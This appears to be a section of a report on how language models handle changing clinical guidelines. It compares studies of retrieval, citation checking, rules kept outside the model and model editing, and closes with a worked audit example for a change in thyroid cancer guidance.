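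None of the studies in this section tested the strongest models on sale in December 2026, so the exact percentages are probably out of date, though the tests are easy to repeat.

### When the model has the new text

Supplying the new guidance with the question doesn't fully solve the problem. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 models an old recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline, for 1,709 real changes. GPT-5 then judged the models' answers:

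| Model | Answer reflected the change | Clinically correct | Included the whole change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

Models rarely ignored the new text altogether. Even Qwen3-4B, a small model, kept outdated content in only 5.9% of its answers. Models more often left out a condition, misstated the strength of the recommendation, or applied it to the wrong group of patients. Some of these omissions are harmless, but two clinicians who reviewed 300 answers judged 144 incomplete and 61 of those clinically incorrect.

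Telling Qwen3-4B to give the new evidence priority reduced outdated content to 4.3% but made no clear difference to how often it included the whole change. A hospital therefore can't rely on a line in the prompt such as "always follow the latest guideline".

GPT-5 also extracted and checked the 1,709 guideline changes, so some of its mistakes could have affected both the questions and the marking. The clinicians were somewhat stricter than GPT-5 on the same answers, which suggests the problem is real.

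### From a dated guideline to a cited answer

In practice, retrieval software has to find the new text before the model can use it. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes the most common method, which is to split documents into short passages and search them by meaning. For a collection of guidelines, the whole process looks like this:

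1. Staff download the guidelines and record each one's issuer, version and date.
2. Software splits them into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. A clinician asks a question. The software converts it in the same way and finds the passages with the closest numbers.
4. The software adds those passages to the prompt.
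5. The model writes an answer and cites a passage for each claim.

A retrieval system's collection of guidelines can be out of date from the start. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025) describes a retrieval system for NICE guidelines that used copies downloaded on 16 July 2025. Those copies cannot include the diabetes advice that NICE published in February 2026. *MDIA* (2026) cites a 99.5% "faithfulness" score for a NICE retrieval system. Faithfulness in this kind of test means agreement with the retrieved text, so a system could score just as well with superseded guidelines.

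Leaving an old version of a guideline beside the new one is also dangerous. Ahmed and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly from memory and added one genuine but outdated document. GPT-5.5 then got 74 of 83 medical questions wrong. In tests on other models, an outdated document overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document, those figures rose to 66% and 75%.

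Many retrieval systems instruct the model to answer only from retrieved sources, to discourage it from inventing facts. Removing old versions of guidance matters even more in a design with this restriction, like Alu and Oluwadare's, because the model can't use correct information from its training instead.

Printing a date on each document helps little. Ahmed and colleagues showed four open models the same old recommendation twice, once with a question dated before the advice changed and once with a question dated after. The models seldom changed their answers. But when the prompt included the date the recommendation stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly in all 50 cases, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less. So a guideline collection should record when each recommendation expired as well as when it was published. Ranking newer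 documents higher in the search was less effective, reducing the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points.

Retrieval can also return the wrong passage, because two versions of a recommendation usually share most of their words and a similarity search doesn't identify the current one. In *Contradictions in Context* (Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues, 2025), five models answered questions about medicines using research abstracts from 1975 to 2025, and their answers became less accurate when similar abstracts contradicted each other.

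More searching doesn't necessarily make a model more accurate. Guan and colleagues gave GPT-5 two sets of search tools. One raised its accuracy on current guidance by 5.6 points, and the other lowered it by about 3. In one failure they examined, the software found the right guideline, but a web search added other documents and the model answered incorrectly.

### Whether the citations support the claims

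A citation is useful to an auditor only if the cited text supports the whole claim. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models' citations meet this standard, using 222 synthetic questions about four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. Fourteen models received the same retrieved sections for each question and had to attach an exact quotation to every claim. Software checked whether each quotation appeared in the guideline, and a language model judged whether it supported the claim. That model's judgements agreed closely with those of two human annotators, both co-authors of the study.

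The table shows results for some of the models as percentages of all the claims each model made. The last column adds claims for which the judge found the missing evidence elsewhere in the retrieved sections.

| Model | Had a genuine quotation | Quotation supported the whole claim | Retrieved sections supported the whole claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
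| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

The larger models usually failed by quoting too little, and almost never invented a quotation. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should take 81 mg of aspirin a day from 12 weeks to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. Its quotation supported the drug, dose and purpose but didn't mention 12 weeks. Across all 14 models, 7,049 claims had a genuine quotation. The quotation gave no support at all to 118 of them and contradicted two.

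It is harder to notice that a quotation only partly supports an answer than that it is on the wrong subject, and such partial support may have misled some of the physicians who tested the CORA retrieval system. Chanda and colleagues suggest testing displays that show whether a source proves the answer or only covers the same subject, and that warn the user when retrieval was weak.

Asking doctors to rate the sources is a weaker check. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), physicians compared AI tools' answers to 620 real clinical questions and rated a specialised medical tool highest for source quality and verifiability. Hospitals can use those ratings to compare products, but not to determine what share of the claims the sources fully support.

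A superseded source can also fully support a claim. Zhang and colleagues' collection included a 2019 guideline on preventing heart disease and newer guidelines on blood pressure and cholesterol, which are both part of prevention. An exact quotation from the 2019 guideline would pass every check in their test even if a newer one had changed the advice. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a supported claim may be out of date.

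### Guideline logic outside the model

Another approach is to use the language model only to read the patient's record, and to keep the medical rules in a separate file. Color Health, an American company, built a system of this kind to list the tests that newly diagnosed cancer patients need before treatment. Al-Dajani, Duchicela and colleagues (2025), in *Expertise Is What We Want*, describe how it works:

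1. A language model reads a guideline and extracts the possible recommendations, the facts each one depends on, and a rule connecting them. Experts review the result.
2. For each patient, a language model answers a list of factual questions with "yes", "no" or "unknown" and cites the sentences in the record that it used.
3. Ordinary software applies the rules to those answers, so the same answers always produce the same recommendations.

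One rule recommends genetic testing for breast cancer patients under 65. If the guideline raised the age limit to 70, an expert would change that rule and save a new version of the file. The hospital could keep the old version to judge past decisions by the guidance of the time. An auditor could read both versions, as with MYCIN's rules. This would be useful in cancer care, where the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of American cancer centres, made more than 200 updates to its guidelines in one year.

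Color tested the system on the records of 50 patients with breast cancer and 50 with colon cancer, running it twice for each patient. A primary care physician changed 260 of the 12,532 factual answers (2.1%) and 135 of the 2,971 recommended tests (4.5%), an average of about 1.3 answers and 0.7 tests per run. Some of the answers were changed because of how the researchers had prepared the records, and they counted 1.3% of all answers as genuine errors. More than a third of those errors involved dates. In one case, the system recorded a patient as over 65 when she had been 56 at diagnosis, which could have kept her from getting the genetic test even though the rule was correct.

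The true error rate may be higher. The physician worked for Color and saw the system's answers before judging them, which can cause automation bias. Nobody prepared an independent set of answers for comparison. The study also didn't test what happens when a guideline changes.

Keeping the rules separate can also cause problems. Hospitals can add local rules that take priority over national ones, and Al-Dajani and colleagues warn that a local rule may unintentionally override part of a national one. An old local rule could therefore keep superseded advice in force after the national guideline changes, so an auditor should check the local rules after each national update.

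### Editing a stored fact or replacing a document

Developers can also try model editing, which alters selected weights or adds a small memory to the model so that it gives a new answer to a particular question. According to *MedREK* (2025), a good edit should also change the answers to similar questions without changing the answers to unrelated ones.

Current methods do not do all of this well. *MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 ways of updating five small models with 283 findings from 2025 onwards about cancer treatments. Each finding is that one treatment is better than, worse than or no different from another. The best editing method, MEMOIR, raised accuracy by 60 percentage points on the original questions and by 51 when the researchers reworded them. The gain fell to 14 points when they reversed the order of the two treatments. When they asked for a treatment recommendation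 without mentioning the comparison, there was no gain. The gains from further training on the new findings declined in a similar way. An edited model can therefore state a new finding correctly but fail to use it when recommending treatment.

Two methods that directly rewrite weights, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, also damaged the models' answers about other cancers. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) is more encouraging, since its method inserted 930 medical facts without harming general ability. But the test included no reworded questions, so it doesn't show whether the models could use those facts beyond the tested wording.

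Retrieval, which doesn't change the models' weights, improved accuracy on the original questions by only about 11 points, partly because a keyword search put the right abstract among its top three results only about 40% of the time. When the researchers supplied the correct evidence directly, accuracy rose by 20 to 50 points on every kind of question, including treatment recommendations. For a hospital, improving the search therefore looks more promising than editing the model.

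Retrieval can also have side effects. Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, updated Qwen3-4B with new cancer guidance and then tested it on general clinical conversations. Its score fell from 0.247 to 0.177 with basic retrieval, and to 0.099 or lower with two editing methods. Training on carefully designed exam questions raised the original score slightly, to 0.263. Larger models may cope better with extra documents, but a hospital that adds retrieval should retest the system on ordinary questions as well as those affected by the new guidance.

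The choice of method also affects what an auditor can verify:

| Change | What an auditor can inspect | What still needs testing |
|---|---|---|
| Edit or retrain the model | The list of intended changes and the new version number | Whether each change carries over to reworded questions and patient cases, and whether other answers have changed |
| Replace a source document | The old and new texts, their dates, and any old copies left in the collection | Whether the software finds the new passage and the model applies all of it |
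| Replace a rule outside the model | The old and new rules, line by line | Whether the model reads the patient's record correctly |

After a language model's weights are edited, an auditor can compare the old and new weights but can't tell from them what medical advice has changed. The only way to check is to question the model, and nobody can ask every possible question. Hospitals also can't edit a model such as GPT-5.5, because the vendor keeps its weights. But they can replace a document or a rule themselves on the day guidance changes, and undo the replacement if it goes wrong.

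### One question before and after a guideline change

Huang and colleagues describe a real change in guidance that an auditor could use. Some thyroid cancers invade nearby tissue in the neck and can't be removed by surgery. Whole-body imaging with radioactive iodine, which thyroid tissue absorbs, used to be routine for these patients. The latest NCCN guidance instead prioritizes immediate external radiotherapy or drugs that act throughout the body.

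Suppose a hospital uses a retrieval system with NCCN guidelines. Before the change, its auditors asked what to do next for a 68-year-old with inoperable thyroid cancer that had grown into the windpipe, and saved the answer. After the change, they ask the same question under several conditions. The results below are fictional.

| Test | Documents the model receives | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full system, before the change | Old passage | Iodine imaging (correct at the time) |
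| Full system, after the change | Whatever the software retrieves | Iodine imaging |
| Model alone | None | Iodine imaging |
| New passage only | New passage, pasted in by the auditor | Radiotherapy or drug treatment |
| Both passages | Old and new | Iodine imaging |
| Both passages, with an expiry note | Old and new, with the date the old advice stopped applying | Radiotherapy or drug treatment |

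Without a retrieved passage, the model doesn't give the new advice, but it applies the new passage correctly when given only that passage. Including the old passage is enough to make it give the old answer again. The auditors then check the full system's log. If the log contains both passages, somebody added the new guideline without removing the old one. If it contains only the old passage, either the new guideline is missing from the collection or the search failed to find it, and the auditors can tell which by checking the collection.

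Other results would point to other causes. If the model alone had given the new advice but the full system had not, retrieval would have changed a correct answer to a wrong one, as in Ahmed and colleagues' experiment. If the model had recommended imaging even with only the new passage, replacing documents wouldn't be enough, and the hospital would need a different model or a fixed rule to block the old advice.

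Auditors can't tell from the "model alone" test whether the training text lacked the change or the older text outweighed it. If the training text ends before the new guideline's publication date, it can't include the change. Otherwise, the auditors can ask the model what changed in the guideline. A model that describes the change correctly but still recommends imaging for the patient has probably learned the new advice without applying it. The auditors may never know for certain which explanation is right for a vendor's model, but either way the hospital has to supply the current guidance itself.

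Auditors should run each test several times, because the answers may vary. After removing the old passage, they should repeat the full-system test with the question reworded and check that the quotation supports every part of the answer. They should also ask about a patient with an operable tumour. This change doesn't apply to that patient, so if the answer differs from the earlier one, the repair may have affected answers about the wrong patients.

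A test's expected answers also need dates. Huang and colleagues also used an older test called MedGUIDE, whose answers on one type of lung cancer had become largely outdated. After Qwen3-4B was trained on current guidance, its score on those questions fell from 32.7% to 23.2%, while its score on cases of the same cancer with up-to-date answers rose from 44.8% to 58.4%. An auditor using only the older test would have rejected an update that improved the model.
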